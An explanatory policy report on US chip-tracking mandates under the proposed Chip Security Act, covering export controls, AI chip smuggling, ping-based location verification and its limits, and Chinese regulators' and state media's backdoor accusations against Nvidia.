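# Do US chip tracking mandates make China less willing to accept hardware verification of AI agreements?

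## The claim and the technology it concerns

A chip tracking mandate is a legal requirement, imposed unilaterally by the United States, that the location of exported AI chips be verifiable. The main proposal is the Chip Security Act, a bill of May 2025 that would make location checks a condition of exporting advanced AI chips. Its sponsors want to catch smuggling to China. Researchers see a second use for much of the same technology. If the United States and China ever signed an agreement on AI, each would need a way to check that the other was keeping it. Using chips or attached devices for this is called hardware verification.

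The discrediting claim is that if Chinese officials come to know chip verification as an American tool for denying chips to China, they may reject it later, when an agreement depends on it. The opposing precondition argument is that no agreement can rely on a mechanism that does not yet work, so somebody has to build and test one first.

The matter became more pressing in 2026. According to Xiao's *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), President Trump and President Xi agreed in May to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. The two governments had held no official AI talks for two years. In July, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support work on tools for deliberately pacing AI development, according to *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace* by Amodo, an engineering firm that builds such tools.

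### AI chips, export controls and smuggling

An AI chip, or accelerator, such as Nvidia's H100 or Huawei's Ascend, is a processor built for training and running AI models. A leading developer may use more than 100,000 of them to train its systems, yet high-end AI chips for data centres made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023, according to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025). Very few companies can make them. Nvidia leads in design, TSMC of Taiwan in fabrication, and the Dutch firm ASML in the machines used for fabrication. Chips are also physical objects, so they can't be copied and sent abroad as data and algorithms can. For these reasons, governments that want a say in who develops advanced AI have concentrated on chips.

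The United States began restricting exports of the most advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) describes the aims as keeping a technological edge and limiting military uses of AI. Trump scrapped Biden's broader scheme in May 2025 and relaxed the controls on some chips, including Nvidia's H200, while Congress sought tighter controls through the Chip Security Act. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) calls the resulting policy "inconsistent and mercurial".

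Smuggling here means getting controlled chips into China in breach of these rules, usually through a third country. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, described how a shell company or distributor in a place such as Malaysia imports the chips legally, relabels them and ships them on, after which the shell company disappears. A shipment may contain a handful of chips or 10,000. Nobody knows the total, but AI Frontiers reported that the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated 100,000 chips for 2024, with a range from tens of thousands to a million depending on the assumptions.

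The export rules do little about this, because they govern the sale and don't track where the chip goes afterwards. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the controls depend on detecting diversion through third countries but provide no means of doing so. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the agency in charge, has one export-control officer for all of Southeast Asia, according to the Atlantic Council's *How the Chip Security Act could usher in an era*. Inspections can also fail. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men connected with the server maker Super Micro over a scheme that Avellar and Grunewald (2026) describe in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*. The conspirators allegedly put non-working replicas with serial-number stickers in place of servers they had already shipped to China, and one allegedly posed as an assistant from a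 local law firm during the inspection. In October 2026, the authorities arrested the owner of a Californian server business on an indictment alleging that more than $300 million of Nvidia-equipped servers had reached China on false paperwork. *5G CATS* (2026), which describes that arrest, notes that investigators have had to piece such cases together from shipping and payment records, months or years afterwards.

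### What a chip can prove, and what its buyer cannot

Location verification is any method of checking that a chip is where its owner says it is. An inspector can do this in person by reading serial numbers in a data centre. Most supporters of the Chip Security Act favour a remote method, which times the chip's reply to a message from a trusted server to calculate the maximum distance the chip could be from the server.

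A timed reply is useful only if it comes from the right chip. Attestation is a cryptographic statement that proves a chip's identity or what software it runs. The chip signs the statement with a secret key, and the matching public key lets anyone check the signature but not forge it. The secret key sits in a protected part of the chip called the root of trust. It has to stay there, because anyone who copied it could have another device answer in the chip's name. Nvidia's H100 already contains such a key, as Harack, Trager and colleagues note in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a long study from Oxford.

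The two most politically contentious terms are "backdoor" and "kill switch". A backdoor is hidden access to a device that its owner has not agreed to. A kill switch lets someone other than the owner disable the device remotely. Checking a chip's location requires neither. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told AI Frontiers that the timing method would disclose nothing about what a customer is doing with a chip, "not even where exactly the chip is".

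A Chinese buyer still has reason to be uneasy, because it cannot confirm that the chip has no functions beyond the one it has heard about. An advanced chip has tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers, and Harack and colleagues know of no way to image them all without destroying the chip. There is also no known way to prove that two chips are identical, so finding nothing in one does not rule out hidden functions in the others. In July 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoor risks in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied that the chip had any backdoors (Fortune, 2025), but examining the chips could not have proved this.

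Policy papers have also discussed location checks together with remote disabling. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that reliable location attestation could offer a way of finding diverted chips and "deactivating them in export-controlled countries". They also discuss licensing, in which a chip performs certain operations only while it holds a valid licence. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, which opposes the Chip Security Act, cites similar proposals from two American think tanks as a sign that Washington could later require kill switches, though the bill itself does not.

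### One state's rules, or two states' agreement

In export enforcement, the United States writes the rule, and American agencies and companies check compliance. The rule excludes China, and enforcing it doesn't require China's consent or its confidence in the result. The mechanism can also be imperfect. Avellar and Grunewald consider one worthwhile if it makes evasion more expensive, even if evasion remains possible.

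An agreement between the two states requires much more. Each has to show that it is complying and judge the other's evidence, while assuming that a capable intelligence service is trying to cheat. Each also has secrets to protect. An export enforcer would like to have precise location data, but under an agreement such data is a serious problem because it could reveal where a military keeps its computers. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, discuss a processor that would sit alongside an AI chip and certify what the chip has done. They expect that early versions "may not even aim to be fully internationally trustworthy", and that such versions would not be acceptable for international use in the long run. Suspicious governments might insist on drawing up a new design jointly and justifying every choice to each other. Another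 option is to use two security processors, one from each bloc, and have the device lock if their outputs differ.

Hardware verification can rely on functions of the AI chip itself (on-chip) or on separate equipment and inspections around it (off-chip). Harack and colleagues think off-chip verification has much better political prospects, because two states could examine simpler equipment together without exposing the leading chipmakers' trade secrets. China could therefore refuse to trust Nvidia's chips and still accept off-chip verification.

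Even so, the two uses overlap a good deal in the literature. *Summary* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), lists two ways of tracking chips under an international agreement, which are inspections of data centres and chips that remotely confirm their own location. US lawmakers want the second for export control. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) goes further and proposes developing export controls into an international agreement. The controls would first preserve the leverage of the United States and its allies over advanced chips, tracking would extend to individual chips, and the arrangement could eventually become a "Secure Chips Agreement" whose members promise not to use their chips for excessively risky training runs. A Chinese official who read that proposal could reasonably see treaty verification as a later stage of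 containment.

### The discrediting claim in four links

The strongest version of the claim runs as follows.

1. The mandate presents chip security as a means of containing China.
2. Beijing reads it as a backdoor.
3. China buys fewer US chips.
4. China then refuses hardware verification in an agreement.

This argument is a reconstruction, since no author appears to have published the whole chain. Published versions of the first three links are easy to find, but few sources state the last one explicitly.

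Supporters of the bill present it as part of a rivalry with China. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the advocacy arm of an AI safety organisation, endorsed it as a way to stop chips reaching "our adversaries" and mentioned Chinese missile simulations. That endorsement is awkward for anyone who hopes to keep export enforcement separate from the verification of AI agreements, since people from the same field are likely to propose verification to Beijing later. *America turns chip trade into a surveillance game* (Zeng, 2025), a commentary from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, described the bill as an attempt to turn commercial hardware into a tool of surveillance and control. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, predicts that Beijing "can and will" present even limited tracking as American overreach and as a reason to rely on Chinese chips.

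CSIS's argument goes no further than markets and self-reliance. Dong Ting, a scholar at Tsinghua University, comes closest to making the final link. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong (2026) complains that terms such as "safety case" and "frontier threshold" have also served as industrial policy and give export controls "a respectable name". Dong argues that when the same words describe a real danger and justify shutting out a competitor, the two purposes become hard to tell apart and cooperation suffers. If "safety case" were replaced with "chip security", this would be close to the discrediting claim. But Dong is writing about how American companies and institutions assess AI models, not about chips, and ends by calling for verification that is "continuous, independent and jointly designed".

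Each step in the chain also does not guarantee the next. China could stop buying Nvidia chips for reasons of industrial policy and still accept inspections of data centres full of Huawei chips. It could also keep buying from Nvidia and reject any verification that relied on an American root of trust. Besides Chinese distrust of US chips, the claim requires evidence that the mandate added to that distrust and that the distrust extends to equipment China would help to design.

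### A different complaint: customers will leave

Most of the published opposition to the Chip Security Act concerns sales. Mike Flynn of the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, argues in DQ India's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* that a mandate would give the impression that US government control is deepening, and that Chinese companies would tempt allies and partners by advertising their own products as "tracking-free". TechNet, another industry group, points to many countries' laws on where data may be stored and who may access it. CSIS draws a parallel with Spain, Portugal and Switzerland, which have reconsidered buying the F-35 fighter partly because they fear American control through its software. Other critics raise objections that don't depend on foreign reactions. Hoefer (2025) argues in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*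 that tracking is unworkable at scale, creates a target for hackers and burdens law-abiding firms.

This commercial backlash argument and the discrediting claim share the premise that tracking reduces trust in the United States. The commercial argument concerns buyers in the Gulf, Europe or Southeast Asia who have other suppliers, while the discrediting claim concerns how Beijing acts in a negotiation. A fall in sales would be poor evidence about a treaty, because Nvidia could lose many customers outside China while Beijing accepted hardware verification, or keep them all while Beijing rejected it. The trade groups speak for companies that would bear the cost of the mandate, which is a reason to check their forecasts against what buyers do. Supporters of the bill predict the opposite effect on the same buyers. The Atlantic Council piece presents location checks as the basis for "trusted trade"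 with partners, and AI Frontiers suggests they could make Washington more willing to approve sales to countries where it now fears smuggling.

### The precondition argument

The case for building verification technology before a treaty exists starts from a widely accepted idea in arms control, that states pass up agreements they would otherwise want if they cannot verify compliance. Verification equipment is also slow to develop. Work on the devices that allowed American inspectors to check Soviet missiles under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty began years before the signing, and Harack and colleagues expect a new on-chip feature to need years of lead time as well. A government that waits for a treaty before starting work may have no equipment ready when an agreement becomes possible.

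Avellar and Grunewald argue that enforcing export controls gives verification methods an immediate use, and with it a chance to test mechanisms that could later support broader agreements on AI. They do not say that an agreement is impossible until such a test has succeeded. That stronger claim, like the full discrediting claim, goes beyond what its most likely advocates have written. Harack and colleagues hold that states could already verify some kinds of AI agreement, though not rules on what data centres compute.

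A tested mechanism may be necessary, and testing it through a unilateral mandate may still put China off. The two arguments conflict only if a mandate is the best available way to do the testing, and there are other ways. Lucid Computing, a start-up that Amodo describes alongside its own work, runs racks of H100 servers as a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the verification methods and publishes the results, including failures. This testing does not require exporters to track chips.

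## What the US tracking mandates would require and reveal

The Chip Security Act that Congress was negotiating in December 2026 would do less than its sponsors first wanted, and much less than one of its cosponsors proposed in 2025. The claim that tracking mandates discredit hardware verification in China depends partly on whether Chinese officials have in mind the current bill, the harsher ideas around it, or American export enforcement in general.

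### From boot locks to the defence bill

In early May 2025 Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, announced plans for a bill that would require the Commerce Department to write rules for tracking exported AI chips and for stopping chips from booting without a proper export licence. Such a boot lock is very close to a kill switch, because whoever issues the licences decides whether the owner can use the chip.

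Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act within days. The House version, H.R. 3447, followed on 15 May, according to FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page, *Chip Security Act*. The House bill called for location verification but not a boot lock, and Foster became a cosponsor. In July the White House's nonbinding AI Action Plan recommended that federal agencies explore using location verification features to keep advanced chips out of countries of concern.

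Reuters reported in August 2025 that US authorities had secretly put location trackers in selected shipments of AI servers that they thought likely to end up in China. Some trackers were on the shipping boxes, and others were inside the packaging or the servers themselves. This method needs no new law and doesn't rely on the chip, but each tracker follows only one shipment and works only until its battery dies or somebody finds it. Exporters and customers would know about the checks in the Chip Security Act, so these covert trackers give Chinese buyers more reason than the bill does to fear secret American devices.

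The bill made little progress until March 2026. That month the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed it and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a rewritten version 42–0 on 26 March.

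Supporters then tried to attach the Chip Security Act to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In June, Bill Huizenga, a Republican from Michigan, offered a chip security amendment to the House version. The House passed that bill in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*, 2026). In the Senate, the Chip Security Act was to be part of the manager's amendment, a package of changes put together by the senators in charge of the bill, according to *Tech* (2026), a news item from the Office of Senator Jim Banks.

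The same package included two other bills. The AI Overwatch Act would impose an 18-month ban on sales to China of chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell, and the MATCH Act would press American allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China. Semafor reported in August that the White House opposed all three bills. Conservative groups, including American Compass, wrote to House leaders to support them.

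Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip bills for the first time on 3 December 2026. *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026), citing Politico, describes the endorsement as significant. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the negotiators needed, and that they expected to release the defence package within days. The Act was still not law on 7 December, when *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (IANS, 2026) reported that Banks was urging the Senate to pass the legislation without delay.

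Congress is considering chip tracking together with a sales ban and an attempt to slow China's chip industry. This supports the first step of the discrediting claim, that the mandate presents chip security as a means of containing China. Even Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which deals almost entirely with chips, has a subsection requiring annual Pentagon reports on how the Chinese military's rocket force uses AI.

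### How the deadlines and duties changed

The bill's deadlines grew longer and its requirements weaker as it advanced. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) compares the committee's version with the original. Rehman is a blogger who wants stricter rules and claims no legal experience. Huizenga's amendment keeps the committee's deadlines and weakens one of the duties.

| | Original bill, May 2025 | House committee, March 2026 | Huizenga, June 2026 |
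|---|---|---|---|
| First security mechanisms required | Within 180 days | Within one year | Within one year |
| Rule on reporting failed checks and tampering to BIS | Within 180 days | Within one year | Within one year, but reporting is optional |
| First assessment of stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years | Within two years |
| Requiring stronger mechanisms afterwards | Commerce must | Commerce may | Commerce may |

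All the periods in the table run from the day the Act becomes law. Huizenga's amendment also changed the main duty. The committee wanted chips to have a mechanism "to the maximum extent practicable", but the amendment requires this only as far as is consistent with the Commerce Department's own recommendations, which are due to Congress within 210 days. If the president signed such a text at the end of 2026, Commerce would have to report by the summer of 2027, propose rules by the autumn and impose the first requirements by December. Rehman estimates that stronger mechanisms might not become compulsory until about four years after the Act passed. These are all deadlines, so Commerce could act sooner.

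Commerce could also waive the requirements, but only if it found that the mechanisms unduly burden American competitiveness and are inconsistent with national security. It would also have to find that its existing powers have not dealt with competition from foreign chips that the rules don't cover, and send Congress a detailed quantitative justification 30 days in advance.

### Which checks would satisfy the law

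The original bill simply required location verification. The later versions would let Commerce choose among several "chip security mechanisms", and most of these involve no signal from the chip. Huizenga's amendment lists four options:

- periodic audits or inventories at the site where the buyer is supposed to keep the chips;
- periodic statements by an American company, or another body that Commerce considers reliable, that all the chips are accounted for;
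- ping-based location verification through a trusted landmark server, using software or firmware;
- any other method that gives Commerce "significant confidence" that nobody has illegally diverted the chip.

The amendment's second option, "attestation", is a declaration by a company, not the cryptographic attestation that a chip produces. Only companies that keep continuous and secure control of the chips, including their repair and disposal, can use it. An American cloud provider running its own data centre in Malaysia could probably qualify, but a local firm that bought servers through a distributor probably could not. Commerce may vary the requirements by region and company.

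Rehman objects to the word "periodic" in the first option. An operator that can predict an inspection can move incriminating equipment before the inspectors arrive, which is why nuclear inspectors also make short-notice visits. The alleged use of dummy servers in the Super Micro case suggests that smugglers prepare for inspections.

The mechanism has to show whether a chip has gone illegally to a "destination of concern". The amendment defines this as any country under a US arms embargo, plus any other that Commerce adds. The definition doesn't name China but includes it, because China is under such an embargo. Moving a chip from Malaysia to Indonesia might break the terms of its licence, but the chip would not be in a destination of concern unless Commerce had added Indonesia.

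As worded, the amendment would require exporters to have a security mechanism for covered chips sent to any foreign country, including those sold to China under licence. Washington still allows some sales of Nvidia's H200 there, case by case. The mandate would therefore affect law-abiding Chinese customers as well as smugglers, though Commerce could choose a light check for those customers.

The mandate exempts chips inside the United States, which makes sense for export control. But it would therefore produce no evidence about American data centres, which any agreement with China would also have to cover.

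### The clause on kill switches and geofencing

Under Huizenga's amendment, nothing in the section may be construed to direct Commerce to require mechanisms that could hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", or that would meaningfully undermine its cybersecurity. A geofence stops a chip from working outside a permitted area. The same rule applies to location verification that needs physical changes to the hardware.

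Supporters can fairly cite this clause against the charge that the bill mandates kill switches, but it is weaker than a ban. Stating that the law does not direct Commerce to require them leaves open whether Commerce may do so, and another item in the same list preserves the department's existing enforcement powers. The amendment also requires Commerce to study methods of preventing "unauthorized use" of chips, and a lawyer could argue that these include ways of disabling them. A sentence forbidding Commerce to require remote disabling, under this or any other law, would have addressed the worry much better. Beijing could also point to Foster's boot lock when it made its backdoor charge in July 2025.

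### How a ping limits where a chip can be

Ping-based location verification has four steps.

1. The landmark server, whose position is known, generates a random number, sends it to the chip and starts a clock. This number is the challenge.
2. The chip signs the number with the secret key in its root of trust and sends the signature back.
3. The server stops the clock and uses the matching public key to check that the right chip signed the right number.
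4. The server converts the elapsed time into a maximum distance.

Because the number is random and new each time, nobody can record an old reply and play it back, or prepare one in advance.

Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. The message has to go out and come back, so each millisecond of the round trip allows at most 100 km between server and chip:

maximum distance in km = 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds

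Suppose an exporter declares that a chip is in Malaysia, and a landmark server in Singapore challenges the chip. A reply after 8 ms puts the chip within 800 km of the server. This rules out Hainan, the large Chinese island nearest to Singapore, which is almost 2,000 km away, and the Chinese mainland beyond it, which is enough for the purposes of the Act. The reply does not prove that the chip is in Malaysia, because a circle of that radius takes in Singapore and much of Sumatra as well as all of peninsular Malaysia.

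A reply after 25 ms means the chip could be up to 2,500 km away. This wider circle includes Hainan and a strip of southern China, but the chip could also be in Kuala Lumpur on a congested line, since cables rarely run straight and every router adds delay. The operator would repeat the challenge many times and keep the fastest reply, because delays can only lengthen the trip. Any reply under about 19 ms would rule out Hainan. If none came, a second landmark server in Kuala Lumpur might establish the chip's location. If it didn't, someone would have to visit the site.

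A fast reply is therefore strong evidence that the chip is nearby, because a smuggler can't make a message travel faster than light. A slow reply is only weak evidence that the chip is far away, since a smuggler can easily add a delay. The figure of 100 km per millisecond assumes fibre all the way. Radio signals travel at about 300 km per millisecond, so a cautious operator could allow 150 km for each millisecond of the round trip. The 8 ms reply would then put the chip within 1,200 km, still well short of Hainan.

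### What the pings would reveal, and what they would miss

Each successful ping gives the server's operator the chip's identity, the time of the reply and the chip's maximum distance from the server. It also shows that the chip was switched on and connected. Replies to several servers narrow the chip's location to the area that is within the maximum distance from each server, which may still be hundreds of kilometres across.

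The Act as a whole could reveal more than a ping does. Huizenga's amendment would allow Commerce to keep a register of the location and current user of every covered chip exported, and to demand the necessary information from anyone involved in designing, selling or distributing it. The register would be more intrusive than pings, and Commerce could fill it from sales paperwork and audits without pinging any chips. Rehman wants to make the register compulsory, partly because the records "could prove super useful for treaty verification later". Rehman, who favours a treaty, is thus asking a US enforcement agency to start collecting evidence for it unilaterally, which is the overlap of purposes that people making the discrediting claim warn about.

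The method can fail in several ways. A stolen secret key would let another device respond from an approved location while the real chip works elsewhere. An intruder who takes over a landmark server can falsify its measurements. Poor connections cause false alarms. A smuggler can also disconnect the chip from the internet, and the operator then learns only that it has stopped responding. Chips also stop responding because of breakdowns and maintenance, but a few thousand stopping together would be good reason to investigate.

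Pings also don't show who is using a chip. A Chinese company can rent computing power in Malaysia over the internet, and pings will correctly place the chips in Malaysia. American lawmakers worry about this remote access too, as Mollman notes in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026), but location checks don't address it. Pings can't find chips that were never enrolled, either. That gap matters more for an agreement than for export enforcement, because the parties to an agreement would need some assurance about the chips that don't respond.

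### CSET's comparison of five methods

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, published the most thorough public assessment of chip location checks in October 2026. Jacob Feldgoise, one of its three authors, explained the findings to Tavenner (2026) in *Should We Track AI Chips?*. The assessment compared five methods: physical inspections, inspections by mail, inspections by video, inventory management tools and geolocation. Geolocation includes pings, satellite positioning and estimates based on the networks a chip connects to.

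CSET assessed whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. The other methods fell short on security, and some also on verifiability or accuracy. CSET recommends that BIS initially accept any method that meets the criteria. This is stricter than the bill, which would let some companies simply declare that their chips are accounted for.

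To compare the two methods that passed, the researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios, modelling what each method would cost and how many diverted chips it would be likely to detect. Pings found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections in every scenario, so the ranking does not depend on a favourable choice of assumptions. But the more cost-effective method could still miss most smuggled chips. The result also does not answer the industry association's complaint that the mandates are untested, because simulations are not field trials. Feldgoise said that pings have "serious limitations" and recommended inspections as a supplement, especially for following up leads.

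CSET expects location checks to help by flagging chips that are out of place and by making smugglers spend money on evasion. Feldgoise calls the amount of smuggling this would deter "unknowable". Tavenner cites a newer estimate that smugglers brought a total of more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, but researchers extrapolate such figures from the schemes that investigators have uncovered.

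### What a network of landmark servers would cost

Published cost estimates for ping-based verification appear to differ widely. One is under $1 million for the whole network. Another is $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, based on 100 to 500 landmark servers at $25,000 a year each.

Most of the gap could come from the number of servers. At $25,000 each, $1 million would run 40 servers for a year. In the example above, one server in Singapore was enough to rule out China for a well-connected chip anywhere in peninsular Malaysia, so a few dozen might cover the main export markets if the operator only needs to know whether a chip has gone to China. An operator who also wanted to narrow down locations, serve countries with poor connections and keep the system running when servers fail would need many more. The two figures may also cover different periods, since one is a single total and the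 other is an annual cost.

Even the highest figure for the landmark servers is only about 4 per cent of the $300 million in servers at issue in the Californian indictment of October 2026. There would be other costs too. Chip designers would have to write and maintain secure firmware, customers would have to keep their chips reachable, and somebody would have to investigate the alarms. Investigators may well be scarcer than landmark servers. BIS has one export-control officer for the whole of Southeast Asia, and if 1 per cent of 100,000 enrolled chips failed a check in a given month, it would have 1,000 chips to account for.

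### Nvidia's own tracking tool

Nvidia's trade association called the mandates potentially infeasible, but the company seems to have said otherwise in private. Foster told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that when he raised the technical safeguards with Nvidia's representatives, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". "They never put anything in writing," he added, according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's requests for comment. Foster's account would be weak evidence on its own, because he is a cosponsor and has an interest in showing that his bill can work.

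Nvidia's actions soon made it more credible. On 1 December, IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reported that the company would require non-American "neoclouds" (cloud firms that specialise in renting out AI chips) to use a tool called Fleet Intelligence, which verifies the identity and location of Nvidia's products for audits by BIS. Two days after the announcement, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China.

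If Nvidia can require such a tool, it can evidently check locations in some form. Withstanding an owner determined to deceive it would be a harder test for Fleet Intelligence, and Foster's recollection of a conversation doesn't show whether it would pass. The new requirement is also narrower than the Act, which would apply to AMD and other designers too. It covers only Nvidia's products and one class of customer, and Nvidia could change it at will.

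If Congress dropped the Chip Security Act, Nvidia could still require some of its foreign customers to report where their chips are, for inspection by the US government. A Chinese official who distrusts American chips because they can be tracked would therefore have grounds for distrust even without a mandate. This complicates the claim that the mandates discredit hardware verification.

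## How Chinese regulators and state media responded

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) summoned Nvidia on 31 July 2025. The Chip Security Act had been introduced less than three months earlier and had made no progress in Congress, so no law required any chip to report its location. The CAC still cited American plans for tracking as one of its reasons, which makes the summons the best evidence for the second step of the discrediting claim, that Beijing sees the mandate as a backdoor.

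### The summons of 31 July 2025

The CAC's notice, only a few sentences long, told Nvidia to explain the risks from "vulnerabilities and backdoors" in the H20 and to submit supporting materials, according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025). The regulator said that US lawmakers had called for exported advanced chips to have tracking and location features, and that American AI experts, whom it did not name, had revealed that Nvidia's technologies for tracking and "remote shutdown" were already mature.

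English versions of the second ground differ. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a press report that Nvidia's chips "have location tracking" and can be shut down remotely. *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (Xinhua, 2025), the state news agency's own English report, instead states that the technologies "have matured", which agrees with Geopolitechs' translation. A company can have a mature technology without putting it in a particular product, so the CAC stopped short of stating that the H20 had a tracker or a kill switch, though its demand took the existence of security risks for granted.

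The CAC didn't name the lawmakers, the experts or the bill. That evening, *Nvidia summoned by China's cyberspace watchdog over security risks* (2025), from the state broadcaster's international channel CGTN, mentioned Senator Cotton's bill and quoted Congressman Foster's view that much of the technology for tracking chips was already built into Nvidia's products. So Foster may be one of the CAC's "experts". But his remark, as CGTN reported it, was about tracking, and CGTN gave no source for the claim about remote shutdown.

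The notice relied on China's cybersecurity, data security and personal information laws, each of which lets regulators summon a company when they find a significant risk. Geopolitechs explains that a summons is not normally a penalty. The fine for failing to fix a security defect is at most 500,000 yuan, or about $70,000. Nvidia had just ordered 300,000 H20s worth about $3.6 billion, according to a Reuters report cited by Asia Times, so the fine was little threat to the company. A formal cybersecurity review would have been much more serious, because government agencies and other operators of critical infrastructure could not buy the chip if it failed. Chinese officials had not mentioned a review, but Geopolitechs thought one likely if Washington kept pushing location verification and Nvidia failed to persuade the CAC. It is uncertain whether the inquiry ended, or how.

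The timing makes it harder to attribute the summons to Cotton's bill alone. Cotton introduced the bill in early May, and the CAC took no public action on it for more than two months. During that time the United States was blocking sales of the H20 to China, a block it lifted about two weeks before the summons, as Tang (2025) reported in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*. Two members of Trump's cabinet, Scott Bessent and Howard Lutnick, then called the H20 a "fourth-generation" chip and said that selling it could slow Huawei's growth in China. Geopolitechs reports that Chinese scepticism about the chip rose sharply after these remarks. On 21 July the Ministry of State Security had also warned on WeChat that foreign chips might contain deliberate backdoors, and suggested that people in sensitive posts use domestic ones. The passages Geopolitechs quotes from this warning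 mention neither Nvidia nor the bill.

One explanation is that the bill worried the CAC from the start and the return of the H20 gave it an occasion to act. Another is that Beijing already wanted companies to avoid the H20 and used the bill as a convenient reason. The notice is consistent with both explanations. If the second is right, without the bill the CAC would have written a different notice but probably still discouraged the chip.

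### Nvidia's denial and its American audience

On the day of the summons, Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors "that would give anyone a remote way to access or control them". On 5 August its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., published a longer statement, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. He wrote that Nvidia's processors "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", and that secret access of this kind is a vulnerability whatever its purpose.

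Reber's main example was the Clipper chip of 1993, an encryption chip that the US National Security Agency promoted. The government kept a way to recover the keys so that it could read protected communications. Researchers then found flaws that could let hostile parties tamper with the system. Reber also distinguished a kill switch from services such as "find my phone", which are optional and under the user's control.

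The statement never mentions China, the H20 or the Chip Security Act. It is aimed at least partly at Washington, since it begins with "pundits and policymakers" who want to require kill switches. Nvidia had a commercial interest in that debate. Sputnik's *英伟达“间谍门”或推动美国收紧对华AI芯片出口立法* (2026), a Chinese-language report from the Russian state news agency, cites a former congressional aide who called the company one of the bill's biggest opponents. Reber also did not say whether Nvidia's chips could support location checks, so the statement is compatible with Foster's later account that Nvidia's representatives privately told him they could carry out the bill's measures.

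The CAC therefore seems to have been roughly right that tracking technology was ready. Neither Foster's account nor Nvidia's later tracking tool supports its claim about remote shutdown, the other half of its second ground.

American opponents of the bill gave Chinese writers some of their best material, and Chinese state media soon quoted Nvidia's arguments against American policy. In the Xinhua commentary that China Daily carried on 17 August, Zeng quoted Reber's phrase "an open invitation for disaster" as a warning about both kill switches and mandatory tracking, though Reber had applied it only to hardwired kill switches.

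### Official media in August

On 1 August an article with a title usually translated as "Nvidia, how can I trust you?" appeared under the name of the People's Daily, the Communist Party's main newspaper. It called on Nvidia to provide "convincing security proofs", in Reuters' wording, and said foreign companies must treat security as a basic requirement. Asia Business Daily's *Chinese State Media Also Pressures Nvidia to Submit Security Evidence* adds that the article told Huang to act on his own words.

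China Media Project, which studies the Chinese press, found that the article never appeared in the printed People's Daily. It was a post on the newspaper's WeChat commentary account by a young editor, Meng Fanzhe, with a chatty video version. Meng signed off as "your Party newspaper commentary guy" rather than "People's Daily commentator", the formal title that marks a text as the consensus of the leadership. China Media Project compares the post to the work of the Global Times, a combative tabloid from the same group that often publishes attacks while the main paper keeps a measured tone. Many foreign outlets treated the post as the newspaper's official view. ThePrint's *China doesn't trust Nvidia chips*, for example, called it a People's Daily editorial.

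The post was still official pressure, since the account belongs to the Party's newspaper, but it is much weaker evidence of a settled policy on chip tracking than a signed commentary in print would have been. The newspaper also asked Nvidia for a kind of proof that no examination of the chips could provide.

Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, made a more specific accusation on 10 August. It said the H20 could be shut down remotely through a hardware backdoor, Samaa TV reports. The account also called the chip technologically backward and bad for the environment, and concluded that consumers "certainly have the option not to buy it", according to The Standard's *Chinese state media says Nvidia H20 chips not safe for China*. The complaints about technology and the environment don't depend on US tracking proposals, and all three read like an attempt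 to put buyers off the chip. Two days later, Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported that the authorities had been privately sending companies notices discouraging its use.

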